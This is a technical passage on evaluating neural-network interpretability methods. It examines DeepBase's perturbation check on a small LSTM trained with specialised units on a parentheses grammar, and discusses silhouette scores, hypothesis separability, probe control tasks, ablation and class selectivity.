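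Precision and recall are also limited by the partial ground truth. A returned unit outside $S$ lowers precision even if it has learned the hypothesis, and a missed member of $S$ lowers recall even if it is redundant. Recall is fairer to a method that scores each unit separately, because if all four specialised units closely follow the same target, each should correlate highly with it regardless of the others.

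For such a method, the experimenter can avoid a cutoff by measuring how often a unit in $S$ scores higher than a unit outside it. There are 4 × 12 = 48 such pairs, and random scores would put the specialised unit ahead in half of them on average. If the four specialised units ranked first, second, fifth and ninth, they would score higher in 41 of the 48 pairs, or 85%.

Sellam and colleagues assess the units above the cutoff with a perturbation check that compares them with randomly chosen units. The check doesn't use the list of specialised units, and the same procedure works on an ordinary network. Specialisation makes it likely that the network contains something for DeepBase to find, but they don't report precision or recall against $S$, so we can't tell how often DeepBase found the units that the experimenter had trained.

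### Swapping one symbol at a time

The perturbation check starts with an input string and a position $k$ in it. Everything before position $k$ stays fixed, so the network always reaches that position with the same activations. The experimenter then replaces the symbol $s_k$ in two ways:

- A baseline swap uses a different symbol $s_k^b$ for which the hypothesis function has the same value as before.
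- A treatment swap uses a symbol $s_k^t$ for which the hypothesis function has a different value.

Writing $u(s)$ for a unit's activation after reading the symbol $s$ at that position, the two changes are

$$\Delta_k^b = u(s_k^b) - u(s_k), \qquad \Delta_k^t = u(s_k^t) - u(s_k)$$

The experimenter repeats this for many prefixes and swaps, which gives one collection of baseline changes and one of treatment changes. The null hypothesis is that both collections come from the same distribution. If the unit behaves as hypothesised, the treatment changes should be larger.

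Sellam and colleagues compare the procedure to a randomised controlled trial. The baseline swap acts as the placebo, measuring how much the unit's activation changes when a symbol is replaced in a way that shouldn't matter. Their example is the sentence "He watched Rick and Morty", with a hypothesis function that detects coordinating conjunctions. Replacing "and" with "or" is a baseline swap, and replacing it with "chicken" is a treatment swap.

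The check is a sensible response to multiple testing, because a unit that matched a hypothesis on the original text by chance should not respond more strongly to treatment swaps than to baseline swaps on new strings.

The swap can also expose a unit that follows the context instead of the symbol. In the first version of the parentheses grammar, an opening parenthesis comes directly after every digit from 0 to 3 and nowhere else. A unit that switched on one step after such a digit would therefore match the hypothesis "this symbol is an opening parenthesis" on every string in the dataset. But the swap leaves the preceding digit in place, so the unit's activation would not change, and the unit would fail the check.

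Fixing the prefix also limits the check to a unit's immediate response. A unit that carries the hypothesis value one step late would fail as well, because its activation at position $k$ depends on the previous symbol. This failure shows that the unit doesn't detect the current symbol, but not that it is unrelated to the hypothesis. Comparing activations a few positions after the swap would reveal such units.

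In the Luigi paper, Sellam and colleagues wanted the other hypothesis functions to stay fixed, but DeepBase's definition doesn't require this. Replacing an opening parenthesis with a digit changes "this is a parenthesis" from 1 to 0, but it also changes the nesting level and "this is a digit". A unit that responds to the swap could be tracking any of the three.

### Measuring the separation

To measure how well the two collections separate, Sellam and colleagues use the silhouette score, a standard measure of how distinct clusters are. For each change, let $a$ be its average distance from the other changes in its own collection, and let $b$ be its average distance from the changes in the other collection. Its silhouette value is

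$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score is the average over all changes. It is close to 1 when the collections are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. It is negative when the changes are on average closer to the other collection than to their own.

Suppose two baseline swaps change a unit's activation by 0.1 and 0.2, and two treatment swaps change it by 0.9 and 1.0. For the change of 0.1, the only other baseline change is 0.1 away, so $a = 0.1$. The treatment changes are 0.8 and 0.9 away, so $b = 0.85$, and the silhouette value is 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. For the change of 0.2, $a$ is again 0.1 and $b$ is 0.75, which gives about 0.87. The two treatment changes have the same silhouette values by symmetry, so the score, which is the average of all four, is about 0.87. If the baseline changes were 0.1 and 0.9 and the treatment changes were 0.2 and 1.0, the score would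 be −0.44.

The silhouette score depends only on relative distances, so dividing all four changes by 100 would leave it at 0.87, although the unit would then hardly respond to anything. The score also ignores which collection has the larger changes. For example, a unit might track the nesting level divided by four. Replacing an opening parenthesis with a closing one lowers the level after the symbol by 2, and the activation by 0.5. Replacing the opening parenthesis with a digit lowers the level by 1, and the activation by 0.25. If every baseline change is −0.5 and every treatment change is −0.25, the collections separate perfectly and the score is 1, but the unit responds twice as strongly to the baseline swap, which should not affect a parenthesis detector. The experimenter should therefore report the average size of each kind of change next to the silhouette score.

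The score is also not a significance test. With two baseline and two treatment changes, the four numbers can be split into pairs in only three ways, so the best possible split would come up by chance one time in three. With more changes, the experimenter can directly test the null hypothesis that the two collections come from the same distribution, by shuffling the labels "baseline" and "treatment" many times and counting how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

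### The parenthesis detector

The check's main success was with the hypothesis "this symbol is a parenthesis". For the baseline, Sellam and colleagues swapped an opening parenthesis for a closing one, or the reverse. For the treatment, they swapped an opening parenthesis for a digit. An ideal detector's activation would stay the same in the first swap and drop from 1 to 0 in the second.

A t-SNE plot, which places similar points close together on a flat map, illustrates one network with $w = 0.5$ and four specialised units. The baseline and treatment changes formed clearly separate clusters for the units that DeepBase had selected, but overlapped considerably for an equal number of randomly chosen units.

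The silhouette scores show the same difference. Sellam and colleagues varied the specialisation weight $w$ with four specialised units in one set of runs, and varied the number of specialised units with $w = 0.5$ in another. The selected units separated the two kinds of swap better than random units at every weight, and the results were similar for different sizes of $S$. The scores are given only as plots, and in both versions of the preprint the text and captions disagree about which plot shows which set of runs. The selected units did better in both plots, so the disagreement doesn't affect the direction of the result, but it makes the plots a poor basis for claims about how large $w$ or $S$ has to be.

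The result shows that DeepBase's selection was much better than a random choice. The test is fairly easy, though, because the parenthesis hypothesis depends only on the current symbol. The classifier gives a high coefficient to a unit whose activation differs between parentheses and digits. The check then replaces a parenthesis with a digit and measures whether the activation differs. The two measurements will agree unless the unit's response depends heavily on context. Units can still fail the check, as those selected for two other hypotheses did.

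The success across all weights is also ambiguous. Even a weak auxiliary loss may be enough to create good parenthesis detectors. But distinguishing parentheses from digits already helps with the main task, so the network could well develop such detectors without any auxiliary loss. Training a network at $w = 0$ would help to settle this. If its selected units separated the two kinds of swap equally well, we would learn little from the check's success about the units that the experimenter had trained.

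### Swaps that the grammar forbids

A swap can turn a valid string into one that the grammar could never produce. For the parenthesis hypothesis, every baseline swap does this under either version of the grammar, because neither version has a position where both an opening and a closing parenthesis could come next. In the first version, an opening parenthesis appears only after a digit from 0 to 3, and a closing one never follows those digits. In the later version, an opening parenthesis is legal only before the string has reached level 4, and a closing one only afterwards.

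The treatment swaps differ between the versions. Under the first version, replacing an opening parenthesis with a digit always breaks the rules, because it leaves two digits in a row outside level 4. Under the later version, the current level's digit can repeat any number of times. For example, changing the first parenthesis in `0(1(2((44))))` to a 0 gives a string that legally starts with 00. Some treatment swaps are then legal, while none of the baseline swaps are. A unit that responded to illegal symbols, rather than to parentheses as such, would respond to the baseline swaps but not to the legal treatment swaps. Its silhouette score could be high for the same reason as the nesting-level unit's.

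In the conjunction example, the imbalance is reversed. "He watched Rick or" could begin a normal sentence, but "He watched Rick chicken" could not. A unit that responded to unexpected words would therefore change more under the treatment than under the baseline, as a conjunction detector should. Replacing "and" with "sleep" would be a fairer treatment, because "He watched Rick sleep" is a normal sentence.

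Illegal swaps probably do limited damage in the small network. The prefix is always valid, so the network receives only one unexpected symbol before the experimenter records the activation. The simplest way for an LSTM unit to detect parentheses is to respond to the input symbol regardless of what came before, and such a unit should behave normally after an illegal swap. But training never included these combinations of prefix and symbol, so neither loss constrains the activations there. A unit could detect parentheses perfectly in every valid string and still fail the check. A grammar with two interchangeable kinds of bracket, such as round and square, would allow a legal baseline swap for every opening bracket.

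### Choosing the comparison units

The random units are a weak control because some of them may be specialised. A group of four drawn from all 16 units includes at least one member of $S$ in 73% of draws, as in the table above, and in 96% of draws when eight units are specialised. Any good detector in the control group shrinks the difference between the two groups, and DeepBase's lead over random units is more convincing because it appears despite this. But the control group contains more specialised units as $S$ grows, which complicates comparisons across sizes of $S$.

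With the answer key, the experimenter can choose better controls. The comparison units could be drawn only from the twelve outside $S$, which would show how much the selected units differ from units with no direct training on the hypothesis. The experimenter could also check the members of $S$ that DeepBase left out. If they do as well on the check as the selected units, the L1 penalty probably dropped them as redundant. If they fail, training may not have specialised them properly, in which case the answer key is wrong about them.

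The size of the network also limits the result. DeepBase had to search only 16 units in one layer of one kind of network. With three hypotheses, that makes 48 pairs of unit and hypothesis. If no unit followed any hypothesis, testing these pairs at the 5% significance level would produce two or three false discoveries, compared with about 9,700 in the largest SQL experiment. The benchmark therefore hardly tests whether the check can handle the large number of false discoveries that motivated it. A larger network would also make the answer key more informative. With four specialised units among 1,000, a random pick would belong to $S$ only 0.4% of the time, so even one correct pick would be good evidence that the method had detected the specialisation.

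## When the hypothesis overlaps with the training task or a simpler cue

Sellam and colleagues also trained units to follow two other hypotheses: the current nesting level, and whether that level is 4. In both cases, the units that DeepBase selected failed the perturbation check, which swaps one symbol and compares changes in activation. The network has to track the nesting level for its main task anyway, and it can recognise level 4 fairly well from the character 4 without counting parentheses.

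### The nesting level

Sellam and colleagues describe the nesting level as "nearly identical to the model task" and report that none of the selected units stood out from randomly chosen ones. The later version of the grammar shows how close the hypothesis and the task are. Since every string opens four pairs and then closes them, the possible next symbols depend only on the level and on whether closing has begun:

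| Level | Has closing begun? | Possible next symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 or ( |
| 1 | no | 1 or ( |
| 2 | no | 2 or ( |
| 3 | no | 3 or ( |
| 4 | no | 4 or ) |
| 3, 2 or 1 | yes | ) |
| 0 | yes | end of string |

A network that predicts well has to carry the level from one character to the next, with or without an auxiliary loss. The task loss doesn't favour any of the sixteen units for this, so any unit that is useful for the task may carry it. Much the same is true of the first version of the grammar, where the possible next symbols depend on the level and on whether the last symbol was a digit.

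The check compares selected units with random ones, so a tie can mean two things. The selected units may not have followed the nesting level, in which case the method failed. Or both groups may have followed it, in which case DeepBase may have been right but the comparison could not show it. Sellam and colleagues report the tie but not how well either group separated the two kinds of swap. High silhouette scores for both groups would mean that both responded to the level, while scores near zero would suggest that neither did.

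The experimenter could also correlate all sixteen units with the level on new strings and compare the results with the list of specialised units. If the four specialised units scored high and the selected units scored low, DeepBase missed the specialised units. If nearly all sixteen scored high, the random units were a bad control. If even the specialised units scored low, the auxiliary loss had failed to specialise them. That could happen if the targets were not scaled to the range of an LSTM unit. Training would then push the units towards their maximum at every level from 1 upwards, and they would barely distinguish level 1 from level 4.

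Some evidence suggests that ordinary units track the level. The parentheses data come from *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for plotting activations. Its test network had two layers of 300 units and was trained only to predict the next symbol, so it is a rough stand-in for a network with a specialisation weight of zero. The activations changed mostly at parentheses, and several units switched on together at nesting level 4. This evidence is visual, and a network with 600 units has far more room for spare copies of the level than one with 16. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) describes a network with eight hidden units that learned to recognise strings mixing six independent kinds of bracket. Six of the units behaved like separate counters. Ordinary training can therefore produce counting units in a very small LSTM, but that task needs six counters, so the result doesn't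 show that a network would make several copies of a single count.

The swaps may also have caused the tie. If the level is measured after each symbol, every parenthesis changes it, so the only swap that leaves it unchanged replaces one digit with another. The grammar allows only one digit at each level, so every such swap is illegal and the new digit indicates the wrong level. A unit could read the level directly from each digit, count only at parentheses, and match the hypothesis perfectly on every valid string. Replacing a 2 with a 4 would shift this unit by two levels, while the treatment swap, from a 2 to an opening parenthesis, would shift it by one. The unit would fail the perturbation check because the baseline swap changed a cue that reliably indicates the level in valid strings.

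### "The nesting level is 4"

For this hypothesis, the function is 1 when the nesting level is 4 and 0 otherwise. Sellam and colleagues replaced a 4 either with another digit, which leaves the level at 4 (the baseline), or with an opening parenthesis, which raises it to 5 (the treatment). The selected units changed in the same way under both swaps. They concluded that the specialised units had probably learned to recognise the character 4 instead of the nesting level, since a detector for that character would switch off in both cases.

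The two hypotheses are easy to confuse. In `0(1(2((44))))`, they differ at only one symbol out of 13, the opening parenthesis that reaches level 4, and their correlation is 0.78. Over a whole dataset, the correlation depends on how often 4s repeat. If the grammar's two alternatives are equally likely at every step, the correlation is about 0.68. If the grammar adds another 4 nine times out of ten, the correlation rises to 0.91.

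The auxiliary loss penalises the shortcut only weakly. A unit without memory, whose activation depends only on the current symbol, can output 1 for a 4, 0.25 for an opening parenthesis (one in four of them reaches level 4), and 0 for everything else. On the worked string, this removes about two thirds of the squared error left by the best constant output. The auxiliary loss encourages the use of memory only through the remaining third, and at the default weight the task loss also affects what the unit learns. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue for studying how models develop during training, and cite a similar 2024 result in which the mix of training data determined whether language models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

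If the inference is right, the four units that the experimenter listed as following the nesting level actually follow a character, so both the ground truth and DeepBase's output are wrong. An inspection method that found all four units would get a perfect score while reporting the wrong property.

However, the evidence for this inference is weaker than it looks, because other kinds of unit would have produced the same result. Once a string reaches level 4, the only legal next symbols are another 4 and a closing parenthesis, so both swaps create strings that never occur in training. A unit that switches on whenever the level is at least 4 matches the hypothesis on every valid string, because the level never exceeds 4. It stays on when a 4 is replaced with another digit and when the level is raised to 5, so it responds equally to both swaps. A unit that switched off after any unexpected symbol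 would also respond equally to both.

The size of the changes would narrow down the possible explanations, but Sellam and colleagues report only that the changes were indistinguishable. A character detector would drop from 1 to 0 under both swaps, while the "at least 4" unit would not change. However, a drop under both swaps would also fit the unit that switches off after unexpected symbols.

A better test uses only legal strings. Under the later version of the grammar, both a 3 and an opening parenthesis can come next at level 3. Replacing the 3 with the parenthesis raises the level to 4, and neither string contains the character 4 at that point. As a baseline, the experimenter can make the same kind of swap at levels 0, 1 and 2, where the hypothesis value stays at 0. A unit that follows level 4 would respond to the swap only at level 3. A detector for the character 4 would not respond at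 any level, and a parenthesis detector would respond about equally at all of them.

A result in *LSTMVis* hints at what this test might find. The tool took the units that were on during the text `(4` and searched for other stretches of text with a similar set of active units. The results included longer runs such as `(444`, but also empty pairs of parentheses, so those units apparently followed the nesting level even where there was no 4 to read. The legal swap would show whether four specialised units in a 16-unit network do the same.

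The legal swap still cannot distinguish "the level is 4" from "a 4 may come next". Under either version of the grammar, a 4 can follow exactly when the level is 4, so the two hypotheses have the same value at every position of every valid string. Whether a 4 may come next is also part of the training task, so "the level is 4" is at least as close to the task as the nesting level itself.

### Measuring separability before training

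An experimenter can check for these problems before training anything, since the hypothesis function and the grammar are both available. What matters is separability, which is how far the hypothesis can vary while everything the training task needs stays fixed. Write $T$ for the part of the string's history that affects the best prediction of what follows. Under the later version of the grammar, $T$ consists of the level and whether closing has begun. One simple measure is the share of the hypothesis function's variance that remains among positions with the same $T$:

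$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\operatorname{Var}(h \mid T)]}{\operatorname{Var}(h)}$$

A value of 0 means that the task state already determines the hypothesis. A value of 1 means that the task state says nothing about its average value. The same formula with the current symbol in place of $T$ shows how much a simple cue leaves unexplained. On the worked string, the three hypotheses in the benchmark give these values:

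| Hypothesis | Variance explained by the current symbol | Variance left when the task state is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| This symbol is a parenthesis | 100% | 54% |
| Nesting level | 60% | 0% |
| The nesting level is 4 | 68% | 0% |

The parenthesis hypothesis scores well in the last column because the network has to read each parenthesis to update the level, but does not have to store whether the last symbol was a parenthesis or a digit. At level 1, for example, the same symbols can follow a parenthesis or a digit. If the network doesn't have to predict the end of the string, the level no longer matters once the parentheses start closing, and the figure for the nesting level rises from 0% to 20%.

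This matches the results, since the only hypothesis with any real separability is also the only one that passed the check. But it is unclear which version of the grammar generated the data. Under the first version, the network has to remember whether the last symbol was a digit, so the parenthesis hypothesis has almost no separability except at level 4. If that version was used, the hypothesis probably passed more because it is simple than because it is separable. A unit can follow it perfectly without any memory, and swapping the current symbol tests whether the unit responds to that symbol.

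*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem in terms of causal inference. Hypotheses that no available observation or intervention can distinguish form an equivalence class, and the evidence can identify the class but not the correct hypothesis within it. In the paper's example, if changes in the data always affect sentiment and topic together, a method that learns from those changes can't recover the two separately. "The level is 4" and "a 4 may come next" are equivalent in this sense on valid strings, but "the level is 4" can be distinguished from "this symbol is a 4" because they disagree at one opening parenthesis in every string.

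Three tests follow from this, listed from least to most work. The first is to correlate the hypothesis function with the task labels and with simple cues, such as the current symbol, the previous symbol and the position in the string. Correlation can miss a nonlinear relation, so fitting a small classifier to predict the hypothesis from each cue is safer. Averages can also be misleading when a property is rare. In the worked string, "the level is 4" and "this symbol is a 4" agree at 92% of positions, but two unrelated hypotheses with the same frequencies would agree at 69%.

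Next, the experimenter can score the units only on inputs where the hypothesis and its rival disagree. For "the level is 4", this means comparing the opening parenthesis that reaches level 4 with the three before it. If such inputs are rare, the experimenter can add more of them to the training data, which also raises the auxiliary loss for units that use the shortcut. If there are none, as with "a 4 may come next", the experimenter has to change the grammar or the hypothesis.

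The last test is to train a control network with $w = 0$ from the same random starting weights and inspect it the same way. If the control network's units score as high as the specialised ones, a high score doesn't show that a method detected the specialisation. Several pairs of networks would be better than one, because the starting weights affect which units end up tracking the level.

It is easy to find a more separable hypothesis for this grammar, such as "this string began with a digit". In the later version, a string can start with either a 0 or an opening parenthesis, and the choice doesn't affect anything after the first opening parenthesis. A unit would still have to remember the choice, so the hypothesis is less trivial than detecting the current symbol.

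### Probes with correlated labels

Researchers who study language models faced the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. DeepBase's logistic regression is a probe. A probe can score highly because the network represents the property, or because the probe uses something correlated with it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, looked at probes that memorise. A probe for parts of speech can do well by identifying each word and remembering its usual label. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task selectivity. They tested it on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with 45 part-of-speech labels:

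| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real labels. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity being easier to read there. This resembles the problem with the character 4, where a simple cue in the input accounts for much of a score that seems to reflect structure.

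Control tasks drew criticism early on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label makes the task too simple, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels. This would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations can't contain information about randomly chosen labels.

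The parentheses network is an extreme case of this because it has only seven symbols. There are 128 ways to label each symbol 0 or 1, and "this symbol is a parenthesis" is one of them. If the activations distinguish the seven symbols well, a linear probe can learn any of these labellings, including a random one. The selectivity of a probe for parentheses would then be close to zero, even if the network contained four perfect parenthesis detectors.

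*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still applies the method to part-of-speech probes in the same form, with a random label for each word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That conclusion is too strong when the property correlates with the training task, because random labels test whether the probe could have memorised its answers, but not whether it reads the stated property or another one that correlates with it.

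A control can also target a specific cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The score is the probability of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The same design would suit the parentheses data, with labels shuffled among occurrences of the same symbol. For "the level is 4", shuffling would affect only the opening parentheses, because only they have mixed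 labels. They are also the symbols on which the character 4 gives no help.

### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network represents a property only when its task requires it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set had 69,652 sentence pairs with every main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and the other was an equally large sample of mixed tenses. A probe predicted tense from one LSTM-based network with 82.79% accuracy when the network was trained on the past-tense set and 82.93% when it was trained on the mixed set, where guessing gives 50%.

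Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance and almost equal.

A synthetic experiment came closer to the DeepBase benchmark. The network read two strings of a's and b's and judged whether they began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues then inserted a c into some of the strings, in four ways that range from no overlap with the task to complete overlap:

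- at random, into half of the strings
- into the first string of a pair whenever it began with an a
- into either string whenever it began with an a, which partly gives away the answer
- into both strings whenever they began with the same letter, which gives it away completely

A probe could detect the c well above chance in all four cases, including the one where it was pure noise. For a benchmark with specialised units, separability is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Units outside $S$ may carry a hypothesis simply because it was in the input, even if the task doesn't use it. Across networks of 10 to 600 hidden units, the effect was weaker in the smaller ones, which is one reason to use a benchmark as small as 16 units. The four ways of inserting the c would also make a good series of test hypotheses, since they change the overlap with the task while keeping the property the same.

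### When a probe prefers the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use correlated features even when the right feature is available and gives perfect accuracy. Their proof covers a common type of classifier, which maximises the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the closest examples. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the maximum-margin solution if it trains for long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate.

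Suppose one unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on the hypothesis and separates all the examples correctly. On the examples closest to the boundary, a second unit, which serves the main task, outputs +0.5 or −0.5 with the same sign. If the squares of the two weights must sum to 1, using only the first unit gives a margin of 1, while weights of 0.89 and 0.45 give a margin of about 1.12. A probe that maximises the margin therefore gives the task unit half as much weight as the hypothesis unit, although this does not improve its accuracy. The task unit can even have the wrong sign on other examples, as long as those are far enough from the boundary.

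DeepBase's L1 penalty changes this calculation. If the absolute values of the weights must sum to 1, moving any weight to the second unit lowers the margin, so the probe gives that unit no weight. But the penalty also favours units with a larger range, and a specialised unit with targets of 0 and 1 uses only half of an LSTM unit's range. If one of the other twelve units follows the nesting level across the full range, DeepBase could return that task unit and leave out the four units on the experimenter's list.

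Kumar and colleagues measure the overlap between two yes-or-no labels by the share $\kappa$ of examples on which they agree, where 0.5 means no correlation between balanced labels and 1 means complete overlap. They test a classifier on the minority of examples where the labels disagree. If its accuracy on these examples is $A$, and a classifier trained without the correlation reaches $A^*$, its spuriousness score is

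$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{A}{A^*}\,\right|$$

For example, accuracies of 60% and 80% give a score of 0.25. In the parentheses data, when "the level is 4" is compared with "this symbol is a 4", the minority consists of the opening parentheses that reach level 4.

They ran experiments on one synthetic dataset and three real ones. In the synthetic one, the main task was to detect number words in a sentence, and the correlated concept was the sentence's length. They started with a main classifier that did not use length, then repeatedly trained a probe for length and deleted the direction it found from the activations. In the early rounds, the probe's spuriousness score was close to 1 for every value of $\kappa$, so the probes relied heavily on the main task's features. The main classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance, and it fell faster at higher $\kappa$. On a dataset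 where words such as "never" correlate with contradiction between two sentences, the main classifier's accuracy also fell to chance at every $\kappa$ except 0.5.

The experiments are also relevant to using a side network to remove the hypothesis from the units outside $S$. Kumar and colleagues trained a main classifier against a probe in this way and found that the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level above 50% that depended on $\kappa$. Even perfect removal would give this result, because the features needed for the main task still predict the concept. If a hypothesis agrees with a balanced task label 80% of the time, a side network can be right about 80% of the time using only information about the task label. Pushing its accuracy down to chance would damage the main task. But an accuracy of 80% doesn't prove that the network has lost the concept, so the experimenter would have to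 test the side network on cases where the hypothesis and the task label disagree.

### Output units as known answers

The hypothesis and the task overlap completely in a classifier's output layer, but researchers still use output units as known answers. A method passes if it describes the output unit for "lamp" as "lamp". CLIP-Dissect, which automatically describes the units of image networks in words, was tested this way. Later tests of unit descriptions, including the comparison of 18 measures by Oikarinen and colleagues, also use output units.

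This works because the task loss fixes which unit has which role. A classifier usually turns its output scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ into probabilities

$$P_k = \frac{e^{y_k}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

The task loss has the same form as in the parentheses network, and its gradient with respect to the score $y_k$ is $P_k - 1$ if $k$ is the correct label and $P_k$ otherwise. Training therefore raises the score of output unit $k$ on examples of category $k$ and lowers it on all others. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but swapping the output units for "lamp" and "wheel" makes the network call lamps wheels. Overlap with the task is harmful in a hidden layer because the task requires the network to represent the information but doesn't determine which hidden units represent it, whereas the labels fix which output unit represents each category.

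The parentheses network also has such units, one for each symbol. A perfect network gives 4 a fixed probability, say one half, of coming next when the level is 4, and zero probability at every other level. The output probability for 4 therefore has a correlation of 1 with "the level is 4". On the worked string, the next best output, for the closing parenthesis, has a correlation of at most about 0.2. The hypothesis that caused so much trouble among the hidden units would be a straightforward test in the output layer, where "the level is 4" and "a 4 may come next" both identify the same unit.

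The ground truth is not exact even in the output layer. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves every probability unchanged, so the loss does not determine the scores themselves. They could all vary together with something irrelevant, such as the brightness of an image, and a method that correlates one score at a time with a label would then give a lower correlation. Using the probabilities, or subtracting the average score on each image, removes this shared component.

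A unit may also respond to a simpler cue that often appears with the labelled concept. If most training images of boats show water, the output unit for "boat" may respond largely to water. Describing the unit as "water" would count as an error, although that description might be closer to what the unit detects. The architecture determines which unit the network uses for boats, but not which image features make that unit respond. Testing whether it responds to boats or to water requires images that contain only one of them, such as boats on trailers and lakes without boats.

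## Whether the network uses the units that follow the hypothesis

DeepBase's auxiliary loss only compares hidden units' activations with the hypothesis function. It doesn't constrain how the rest of the network uses those activations, so a unit can follow a property perfectly and still have no influence on the output. Suppose one of the four specialised units detects parentheses without error, but all the weights from it to the output and to the other hidden units are zero. A method that looks for units that track parentheses should return this unit, while a method that looks for units the network relies on should leave it out. The list of specialised units is therefore good ground truth for testing methods that look for correlation, but it may be wrong for methods that claim to find causally important units.

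Joshi and colleagues describe this difference using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims. In their example, a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request. This association supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes the refusal. A claim about effects requires changing the activations and checking whether the model refuses more or less often. By this standard, DeepBase's affinity scores are evidence of association only. The perturbation check intervenes on the input, so it can show that changing a symbol changes the unit's activation, but not that changing the activation changes the prediction.

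### Removing the specialised units

The usual way to test whether a network uses a unit is ablation, which means removing the unit, or fixing its value, to see whether the output changes. Sellam and colleagues mention removing the high-scoring units, retraining the network and measuring the effect on its output, but they leave this to future work. A retrained network may learn to do without the missing units even if the original depended on them, so to test whether the original network uses the units in $S$, the experimenter has to keep its weights fixed and change only the activations.

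The experimenter should also ablate all of $S$ together, because ablating the units one at a time and counting wrong predictions can suggest that none of them matter even when the network uses them all. Suppose $S$ has four units and the network is choosing between two next symbols. The correct symbol's logit minus the other's is −4 plus 2 for each unit that is on. With all four units on, the difference is 4, and the network gives the correct symbol a probability of 98%. Fixing one unit at zero reduces the difference to 2 and the probability to 88%, so the network still predicts correctly. With two units at zero the probability is 50%, and with all four at zero it is 2%.

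Removing any four of the network's 16 units will probably do some damage, so the experimenter needs to compare the result with that of removing groups of four from the other twelve. It also helps to measure the effect on each symbol separately. A 2018 study of image classifiers found that ablating units that respond to one category lowered accuracy on particular categories, but gains on others often left overall accuracy unchanged.

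The result also depends on which value replaces the unit's activation. If a detector has targets of 0 and 1, zero means "not a parenthesis". But if the targets are −1 and 1, the rest of the network has rarely received zero, and an odd prediction might only show that the network can't handle unfamiliar values. The average activation has the same drawback. An activation taken from a different string is at least a value that the unit really produces.

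The effect of ablating $S$ would depend on the hypothesis. "This string began with a digit" is highly separable from the task, so a network can predict well without using a unit that tracks it. The task does require the nesting level, but the twelve other units may supply it. In both cases the network might not use $S$. A separable hypothesis is therefore good for testing whether a method detects tracking, but for a causal method it mainly provides a negative case, a group of units that the method should not return.

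### Changing how selective the units are

A different approach is to discourage a whole network from developing a certain kind of unit and see whether it performs worse. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did this with class selectivity, which is how strongly a unit in an image classifier prefers one category. They measured it as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

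where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its preferred category and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all the others. A unit with averages of 0.6 and 0.2 has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with no preference and 1 for a unit that responds to a single category.

They then subtracted $\alpha$ times the network's average selectivity from the task loss, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. Lowering selectivity did surprisingly little harm:

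| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | divided by about 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | divided by about 20 | about 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | divided by 10 | about 1% lower |

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value they tried, and at $\alpha = 5$ ResNet18's accuracy was down to about 25%.

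The loss could have spread the networks' selectivity over combinations of units, much as a random rotation does, instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations. Even these became less selective as the penalty grew, so the loss had not merely redistributed the selectivity.

The experiment shows that image classifiers can do without much of their class selectivity. It does not show that an ordinary classifier makes no use of its selective units, because a network trained under the penalty may have learned a different solution. Leavitt and Morcos prefer their method to ablation because ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. But the benchmark with specialised units concerns whether a trained network uses the units it has, and ablation is the method that addresses this.

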